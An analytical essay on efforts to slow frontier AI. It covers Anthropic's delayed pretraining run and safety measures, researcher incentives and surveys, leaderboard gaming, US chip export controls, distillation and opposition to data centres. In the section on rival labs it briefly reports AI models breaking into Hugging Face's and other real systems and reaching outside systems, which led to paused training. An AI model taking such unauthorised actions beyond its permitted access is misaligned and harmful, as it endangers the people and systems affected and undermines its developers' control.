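Anthropic described its postponed pretraining run in two documents, five weeks apart, for different readers. The one for investors was its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. In the risk factors section, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It added that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors "that do not adopt similar constraints".

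In his public essay of 30 November, Amodei changed the stated length of the delay to "at least six weeks" and added alignment to security as a reason for it. He presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the laws he was proposing. He wrote that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was not satisfactory.

Tech Trenches sums up the contrast as "Same fact, two audiences". The two accounts are consistent but suggest different motives. Preventing theft of the model weights serves a company's commercial interest as well as public safety, because a rival that stole them would catch up at once. Alignment, which is harder to explain as self-interest, is prominent only in the later account. thezvi read the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety and treating pacing as something for the whole industry to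 do together. A month later, the company presented the delay as a step it had taken on its own.

Either document may be slanted. Lawyers list every danger they can think of as a risk factor because an omission can lead to a lawsuit. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. A warning that safety "could" slow the company is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expected it to. The statement that the company had already delayed a training run is stronger evidence, because a false statement of fact in a prospectus carries legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, believes Anthropic rescheduled something.

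WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay was published. A large index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But they probably didn't think a six-week delay would do serious damage, or the shares would have been unlikely to rise so much.

Public pressure in the autumn may also have contributed less to the delay than the timing suggests. By July, Anthropic's policy already included plans for "moonshot" security projects and for logs of all critical development work, to prepare for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. So before Jacob Coxon resigned and Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic had planned some of the work for which it later postponed its training run.

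### Staff, waiting periods and what outsiders can check

Before November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning (training by reward), pretraining and inference teams. In November it began moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. thezvi puts the company's September headcount at about 5,300, so the second group is roughly 2% of the staff. It must be a larger share of the people who can build frontier models, and losing team leaders may slow the teams they leave. Some of the work will also benefit the business. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems and built restricted computing clusters that protect its algorithmic secrets as well as its weights.

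The 14-day waiting period is the only one of these measures aimed directly at AI-accelerated research. It applies to each new model that advances the frontier, but work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, in which case they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them during those two weeks. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

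The table sets the measures side by side.

| Measure | Cost to Anthropic | What continued | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos held back, February to June | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Sales of other models and rapid revenue growth | The release date, but not when the model was ready |
| Pretraining moved from November to January | At least six weeks on one model | New products in September and November | Neither the old date nor the new one |
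| 14-day waiting period | Two weeks without the newest model in capability research | Safety research with the new model | Almost nothing unless Anthropic publishes its records |
| Hold on some general releases | Sales of those models | Sales of existing models | That the models are not on sale |
| More than 100 staff reassigned | About 2% of the workforce, including senior people | The rest of the company's research | Very little |

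Anthropic released its products on time throughout. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the IPO. Because a growing share of models' improvement comes from post-training, a company can postpone a pretraining run and still sell better models in the meantime.

The measures are hard to check partly because outsiders can see a release but not a company's decision against releasing earlier. The public record therefore probably understates how often companies hold back. It may also overstate their restraint, because a company can describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches points out that the company has named nobody to check those decisions.

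### Restraint at rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has held back under competitive pressure. It paused some of its training in 2026 after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI did this even though it had a competitive reason to hurry. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and thezvi considered it clearly the best model on offer.

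OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, because a model that takes unauthorised actions endangers the customers who use it. Even so, the case fits the idea that advice works best from inside a company. It also followed a summer in which models from several companies broke into real systems, and those incidents, rather than the researchers' arguments, may have persuaded OpenAI. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning after four of its models reached outside systems.

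The best example of one company copying another's precaution is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside the company and can publish findings without its approval. Infobae noted in September that no other laboratory had such a scheme when Amodei promised evaluators desks, badges, company computers and access to staff. OpenAI then made a similar commitment, though no law required it. This fits the idea of a race to the top, but the White House was also encouraging the practice. Hosting evaluators costs a company less than delaying a model, and they are the people best placed to confirm whether it kept a promised delay. But thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets from competitors.

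## Surveys and publication data on what researchers are rewarded for

The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted normal AI research, in which people earn pay, jobs and reputation mostly by making models perform better. If those rewards are strong enough, experts could agree on a warning and still continue the work they had warned about. But this explanation works only if most researchers want slower progress, which the surveys do not clearly show.

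### Who employs the researchers

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) documented a shift of people and resources from universities to companies. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry. By 2020, almost 70% did. Companies hired AI professors away from universities at eight times the 2006 rate. They built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

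Much of the shift is due to money. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while the US government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion. That compares the whole world's companies with one government, but Google's parent company alone had spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019. Companies can therefore offer higher salaries and far more compute. In 2021, the average company model for recognising images was 29 times as large as the average academic one, so researchers who want to work on the largest models have few employers to choose from.

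The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly collection of data on the field, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly for state-of-the-art performance, so the list favours organisations that can afford large training runs.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which examined AI papers posted online before peer review, found that universities still write most of them. The movement of graduates away from universities may also have reversed. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the Stanford data, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024 and that the new PhDs took academic jobs. If this lasts, universities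 will regain some of the talent they lost, but not the compute.

Companies also fund outside research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers have become more numerous and more influential, and that their citations are more insular than those of other papers.

All these counts miss research that companies keep secret. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. Although publication data are a good guide to what universities reward, they are therefore unreliable for judging what happens at the frontier.

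### What influential papers present as valuable

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the main non-technical parts of each paper sentence by sentence and recorded every property presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Most papers (68%) mentioned no social need that their work might serve, and nearly all (98%) mentioned no possible harm. The share of papers with funding or authors from companies nearly doubled over the decade, to 79%.

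The readers agreed only moderately about which values appeared in a given paper, but a few disputed sentences would not explain a gap as wide as 96% to 2%. It is less clear what the gap means, since someone who proves a theorem about a learning algorithm may have little to say about society. Researchers also write to please reviewers, so the papers are better evidence of what reviewers reward than of what the writers care about. The sample ends in 2019, a year before NeurIPS first required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work.

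Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety. The share would be larger if the definition of safety included all work on bias, privacy and policy. The estimate also excludes AI companies' unpublished safety work, which outsiders cannot count.

### How leaderboards direct effort

A benchmark lets researchers show that a new method is better than an old one, which makes it useful for science and also for careers and marketing. The best-measured case of what follows is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method also used for ranking chess and video-game players. On the usual scale,

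chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A 17-point lead means that users prefer the higher-ranked model only 52% of the time, but it can put that model several places higher in the ranking.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the organisers of Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Every score contains some luck, so the best of 27 will on average be too high even if all the versions are equally good.

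To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, so a company that could hide the lower score would have gained those places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

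Companies can also train their models for the Arena. Each time a company's model takes part, the company may see the user's request, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all this data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on an automatic test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

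Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models were on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the complaint. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing because it requires no assumption about anyone's motives.

The reward system therefore sometimes raises scores without improving models as much. Leaderboards still push real work towards whatever they measure, and developers don't improve their models' rankings by waiting for more safety tests. A respected safety benchmark could also direct effort if customers or employers cared about the result. Critics can sometimes change the rules too. Singh and colleagues believe their questions helped prompt the Arena's organisers to publish a testing policy in December 2024, though they saw unequal treatment continue afterwards.

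### The pressure to publish

Academic researchers need papers to get jobs and grants, and AI has made papers easier to write. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the main website for posting scientific papers before peer review, doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions to the AI section grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026, The Insider reports.

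On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap. Submissions still rose that month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and it might have risen more without the limit. The limit is easy to get around, since a paper counts only against the co-author who uploads it.

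When papers became easier to write, some people wrote more of them, as one would expect if careers depend on the number of papers published. But Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small share of authors for many of the weak papers, so the pressure on the typical researcher may not have doubled. The figures also cover all the sciences on arXiv. Weak papers probably contribute little to frontier AI, where companies reward people for better models and often prefer that they publish nothing.

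### What researchers say they want

The largest survey on the preferred speed of AI progress dates from autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, a response rate of 15%. One question asked respondents what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed "affects all projects equally".

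| Preferred change in speed | "Much" | "Somewhat" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 15.6% | 22.8% | 38.4% |
| None | – | – | 26.9% |
| Slower | 4.8% | 29.9% | 34.7% |

Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (38%) than slower progress (35%). The question assumed that any change in speed would apply to all projects, which removes the fear of losing to a rival. In the race models, developers would often slow down together if they could trust one another. Even so, about two-thirds of these researchers did not want slower progress.

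The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 70% of respondents thought society should give safety research a higher priority. The response rate was low, so these figures may be off, since people who ignored the invitation may think differently.

Opinion may have changed since, but later surveys are smaller or cover other topics. Researchers at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and found them divided over AI's effect on society, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty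 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

The most recent poll is from October 2026, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay on pacing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online, and nearly 40% said development of the most advanced systems should slow down. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be more than nine percentage points, so the result is compatible with no change since 2023. The two polls also asked different questions. The warnings in 2026 may have changed researchers' opinions, but this poll is too small to detect anything except a very large shift.

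The American public seems more worried than the researchers. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

So the rewards of research conflict more with researchers' views on safety than with their views on speed. Perhaps a third to two-fifths want slower progress, whereas a large majority wanted more priority for safety research, which makes up a few per cent of published work. But that majority was talking about society's priorities, and a researcher can want more safety research without wanting to do it.

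### Why worried researchers keep working

Grace and colleagues found a similar attitude when they asked about alignment. More than half of the respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today. A young researcher has a practical reason to leave a problem to others if it is hard and produces few publishable results.

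In the same survey, 68% of respondents also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. People are often both hopeful and worried about AI. The blog essay *We Should Slow Down* expresses regret at missing the chance to sign the July 2026 letter in which company staff called for a slower pace, but its writer was also "tremendously excited" about what small companies would build with free models.

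Then there is replaceability. Suppose a company employs 1,000 equally productive researchers, and one who resigns in protest is replaced by somebody 90% as good. The company loses 0.01% of its research labour, and the person who left loses a salary and access to the best models. On that arithmetic, resigning is a large sacrifice for almost no delay. Researchers may even underrate their joint importance. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower progress would have been with half of one input over the previous decade, respondents thought that researcher effort and better algorithms mattered least and cheaper computing mattered most. (Many answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.)

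The arithmetic fails if 300 people leave together, because the company could not quickly find 300 good replacements. It also leaves out what other people learn from a resignation. After Coxon left Anthropic, several current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported his warning, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. One was Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low. Someone who believes this and works on alignment can reasonably think that leaving would make matters worse.

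Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, said that no single company or country could solve the problem. *We Should Slow Down* finds no way to slow down "except government". Both views fit the race models, and someone who holds either can sincerely favour a slowdown while continuing to improve AI models until it happens.

### Safety research that raises capability

Some researchers avoid the conflict by working on safety, but that work can speed up progress too. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, developed an early version in 2017, partly because it is hard to write down exactly what an AI system should aim for. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers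 of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. The method then helped make ChatGPT a product millions of people wanted to use, and ChatGPT set off Google's "code red".

Safety research was only partly responsible for that sequence. OpenAI had a commercial reason to make its models follow instructions, and simpler training on examples of good answers already achieved part of the gain. Without the safety researchers, the company would probably have reached a similar product somewhat later. The method also made models less likely to produce harmful answers, which was one of its purposes.

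Grace and colleagues defined safety research for their respondents as research whose main aim is to reduce risk rather than improve capabilities. Under that definition, work on human feedback can count as safety research however much it improves the product. Companies have the most reason to pay for this kind of work, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. They have less reason to pay for tests that could delay a release. A campaign for more safety research may therefore win funding that helps companies build better products sooner, unless the campaign specifies the kind of work.

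## Chip export controls and opposition to data centres as natural experiments

Politics can restrict the computing power available to AI researchers. Since October 2022, the US government has limited China's access to advanced AI chips. In 2025 and 2026, hundreds of American towns and counties blocked or paused the construction of data centres. Both cases resemble natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a comparable one. However, the groups here differed from the start, because the government targeted China because of its strength in technology, and developers choose where to propose data centres.

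### Four years of chip controls

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022 to keep China from getting chips that could help modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia slightly modified its products to stay within the limits. Heim writes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the resulting A800 and H800 chips made DeepSeek's rise possible. A year later, BIS changed its technical standard to cover such chips and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to prevent resale. In December 2024, it also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need, but news of the rule had leaked in July and Chinese companies had stockpiled several years' supply.

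In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review.

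Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented access abroad to chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. American rules did not clearly forbid this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), although BIS now maintains that the rules have forbidden it since 2023.

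A rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in any data centre worldwide that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent company access to computing power above a threshold. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is low, since a frontier training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule's full effect will not show before 2027.

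### Who wanted the controls

The stated reason for the 2022 rules was military and unrelated to AI escaping its makers' control. Outside experts supplied analysis, with mixed results. In October 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration was considering sales of the B30A, a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's best. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, assessed the consequences in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025). In December, it published a similar assessment of the older H200, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025). Shortly afterwards, Semafor reported that the government would allow H200 exports. The January rule covered the H200 and weaker chips but not the B30A. IFP may have helped to stop sales of the stronger chip, but the sequence of events cannot establish that.

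Trade gave the US government a reason to avoid stricter chip controls, because China can restrict the rare earths that American weapons and electronics require. The two governments had agreed a truce over rare earths in 2025. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that by September 2026 the administration had avoided harsher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. According to The Vanguard, the November rule appeared days after Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to one of Nvidia's customers. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials had probably been working on it for more than a few days. The scandal is more likely to have affected its timing than its content.

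Anthropic gives a reason that does concern advanced AI. In September 2026, Amodei asked the government to withhold chips and stop smuggling so that democracies would have a large enough lead to slow down safely. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that the company had already called for tighter controls in July. Anthropic also gains commercially when its Chinese competitors are short of chips. Export controls had existed for almost four years by the time Anthropic linked them to slowing down, so this argument cannot explain their origin.

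### Turning compute into months

Every frontier model since 2023 has been American on Epoch AI's index, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap would probably be longer if it depended on computing power alone. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on the past relation between compute and capability, IFP concludes that this advantage should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies have made up 6.5 of those months through distillation.

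A simple formula gives the same result. If both countries know the same methods and one has 16 times the compute, the other needs as long to catch up as effective compute takes to grow 16-fold:

lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

A 13-month lead implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, as it would if training compute grew fivefold and efficiency 2.6-fold. That efficiency gain is close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for pretraining. Ho's later best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in training compute, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year and the lead would be shorter.

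The compute ratio is also disputed. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, though the American chips are better. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* cites Epoch AI figures that put the United States' share of the computing power supplied since 2022 at more than seven times China's. The table applies the formula to all three ratios.

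| Measure of the American advantage | Ratio | Lead at 13-fold growth | Lead at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips (CSIS) | 3 | 5.1 months | 3.4 months |
| Computing power supplied since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 7 | 9.1 months | 6.0 months |
| Computing power of the top companies (IFP) | 16 | 13.0 months | 8.5 months |

Given the real gap of about seven months, distillation would account for six months in one corner of the table and for nothing in half of the cells. IFP's ratio is probably the most relevant of the three because it compares companies rather than countries. But CSIS argues that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one company to match the frontier. If pooling gave a Chinese company four times its current chips, it would gain 6.5 months by the formula, as much as IFP attributes to distillation.

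### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation helps lagging companies more than it used to because of how American companies now train their models. American companies use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from those that work. A company that uses distillation trains on the finished solutions and skips most of the computation needed to find them.

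IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments, because it had little other evidence. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics exam after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. The experiments show that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one, but they are a shaky basis for estimating how many months a nearly leading model gains. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the gain to having four times as many chips. That figure isn't separate evidence, because four is the square root of 16, which is half of the 16-fold advantage on a logarithmic scale.

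Distillation is widespread. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. China's commerce ministry denied similar accusations by American security agencies and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical paper from Fudan University, calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

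Followers also have other ways to learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. According to ChinaTalk, datasets and training exercises become much cheaper a few months after American companies first pay for them. IFP's method may therefore count some ordinary imitation as distillation.

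A better test has begun with Anthropic's new defences against distillation, which the company says have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7% of its revenue. If distillation accounts for half of the potential lead, the gap should widen well beyond seven months during 2027, unless the distillers find a way around the defences. Coding is hard to protect because a company can hide its model's reasoning, but the customer still sees the files the model edits and the tests it runs. The crackdown on rented chips starts at the same time, so if the gap widens, researchers will not be able to tell which of the two measures caused it.

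### Uncounted chips and unreleased models

A lapse by one supplier added more to China's chip supply than smuggling did. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Heim estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about a million H100s, whereas the highest estimates of smuggling are usually in the tens of thousands of chips. In 2026, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours.

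China's domestic production adds less. Feith, writing on the website of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce computing power equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American production. If China had twice as much compute as IFP estimates, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would halve from 16 to 8, but the expected American lead would fall only from 13 months to just under ten.

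The seven-month gap depends on release dates. American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. Releases are also irregular. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. The measured gap shrinks with each such release, then grows until the next one.

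Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Stanford's AI Index put the difference in scores at only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A small difference in scores can represent many months of work if progress on the test is slow. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though a recent change in that index's method had slightly lowered Chinese scores.

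### Does scarcity make companies efficient?

Some observers think the controls led Chinese companies to use limited computing power more efficiently. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who contrast lean Chinese development with American laboratories' reliance on plentiful Nvidia chips. DeepSeek is the usual example because it said it trained its famous model for about $6 million.

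ChinaTalk answers with an argument from Anson Ho of Epoch AI. A chip shortage makes efficiency more valuable, but it also limits the experiments a company needs to find efficient methods, so there is little reason to expect the company with fewer chips to find them first. American companies also adopt useful Chinese inventions and can apply them to far more chips. DeepSeek is a poor example of what scarcity produces, because it relied on H800 chips, which the 2022 rules had failed to stop. Scarcity may well have changed what Chinese engineers worked on, but it would undo the effect of the controls only if it gave Chinese companies a lasting advantage in methods, and nobody has shown that it did.

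### How much of the shortage the controls caused

China's shortage of compute can't all be attributed to the export controls, because Chinese companies also have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. If that 4.5-fold difference were typical, money alone would account for about seven of IFP's 13 months. By Stanford's figures, private investment in AI is 23 times as high in the United States as in China, which would explain more than the whole compute gap. But the controls may have caused part of the difference in spending, since investors have little reason to fund a company that cannot buy chips. Beijing has also added to the shortage. To protect China's own chip industry, it told Chinese companies to hold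 off buying H200s after Washington approved their sale.

Sudden changes in enforcement give clearer evidence. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. This establishes an effect on hardware, but the evidence for an effect on models is mostly press reports. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Tom's Hardware article citing Reuters. The same article estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months if the crackdown on distillation slows Chinese developers further.

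That estimate is conditional, and it depends on distillation as well as chips. A postponed release also doesn't necessarily mean slower progress, since the later model could bring a larger improvement. Still, Zhipu's delay is consistent with the estimates based on compute. The controls have probably delayed Chinese companies by some months, though how many is uncertain. Chinese models have still improved at roughly the same pace as American ones.

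### Towns against data centres

American companies have instead met local opposition to data centres. In February 2026, a developer's plan for a data centre in New Brunswick, New Jersey, failed less than two weeks after it became public. More than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80, and the council voted unanimously to return to its original plan for a park on the site, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

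The main record of disputes over data centres comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and found that local concerns, such as electricity bills, water, noise, property values and green space, motivated most opponents. The report does not list fear of advanced AI among the common themes. In 2025, opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026).

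More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoria on data centres, and in July 2026 New York's governor paused state permits for those that draw 50 megawatts or more. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that other governors were wary of following New York. Voters, however, favoured tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by the day after the November midterm elections, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

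### Slower building or a different county

The dollar totals do not measure how much computing power the country lost, because "blocked or delayed" combines cancelled projects with projects that lost a few months. In the first report, only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked. If the proportion were the same in early 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion would have been blocked. For comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, though that sum includes chips and foreign sites, while a blocked project's price covers several years of construction.

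Capacity figures are scarcer. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 may arrive late. Power shortages and permits also contribute to the delays, so local opposition must account for a smaller share. The individual projects that opponents have stopped are small compared with the gigawatt-scale sites that frontier companies now build. Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* reports that the council in San Marcos, Texas, refused to rezone land for a 200-megawatt data centre.

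Construction may also have moved elsewhere. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have paused data centres since February 2026, for periods from several months to a year. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* quotes two Republican legislators' objection that "it gets built somewhere else", perhaps in Virginia or overseas. They were arguing against the moratoria, but their reasoning is sound. A model's capability doesn't depend on which state it is trained in, so a company that loses one site loses mainly the time it takes to find another.

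National figures show no slowdown so far. Epoch AI estimates that the American share of the world's new AI computing power rose from about 72% in 2025 to 78% in the first half of 2026. But large sites take about two years to build, so the chips installed in 2026 mostly went into buildings that nobody had opposed early enough to stop. If the refusals of 2026 reduced construction, the effect should appear in 2027 and 2028. Only a large reduction would matter much, because the computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a permanent loss of a fifth of the total would set it back by about three months.

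Future counts of blocked projects may understate the effect of opposition, because they leave out projects that were never proposed. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that local and state governments increasingly pass restrictions before any developer arrives. The firm sells its reports to people who worry about political risk, so it has an interest in finding more of it, but this omission would make its figures too low.

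### Opposite effects on the race

Chip controls and data-centre moratoria both restrict a physical input, and companies have escaped both by going where the restriction did not apply. Chinese developers rented chips in Malaysia, and American developers can look for land in the next county. The chip controls have been harder to escape because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the best chips, and the Dutch government cooperates with Washington. Counties have no such monopoly, so a rule would leave developers with nowhere convenient to go only if it covered a whole country or most of the places with enough electricity.

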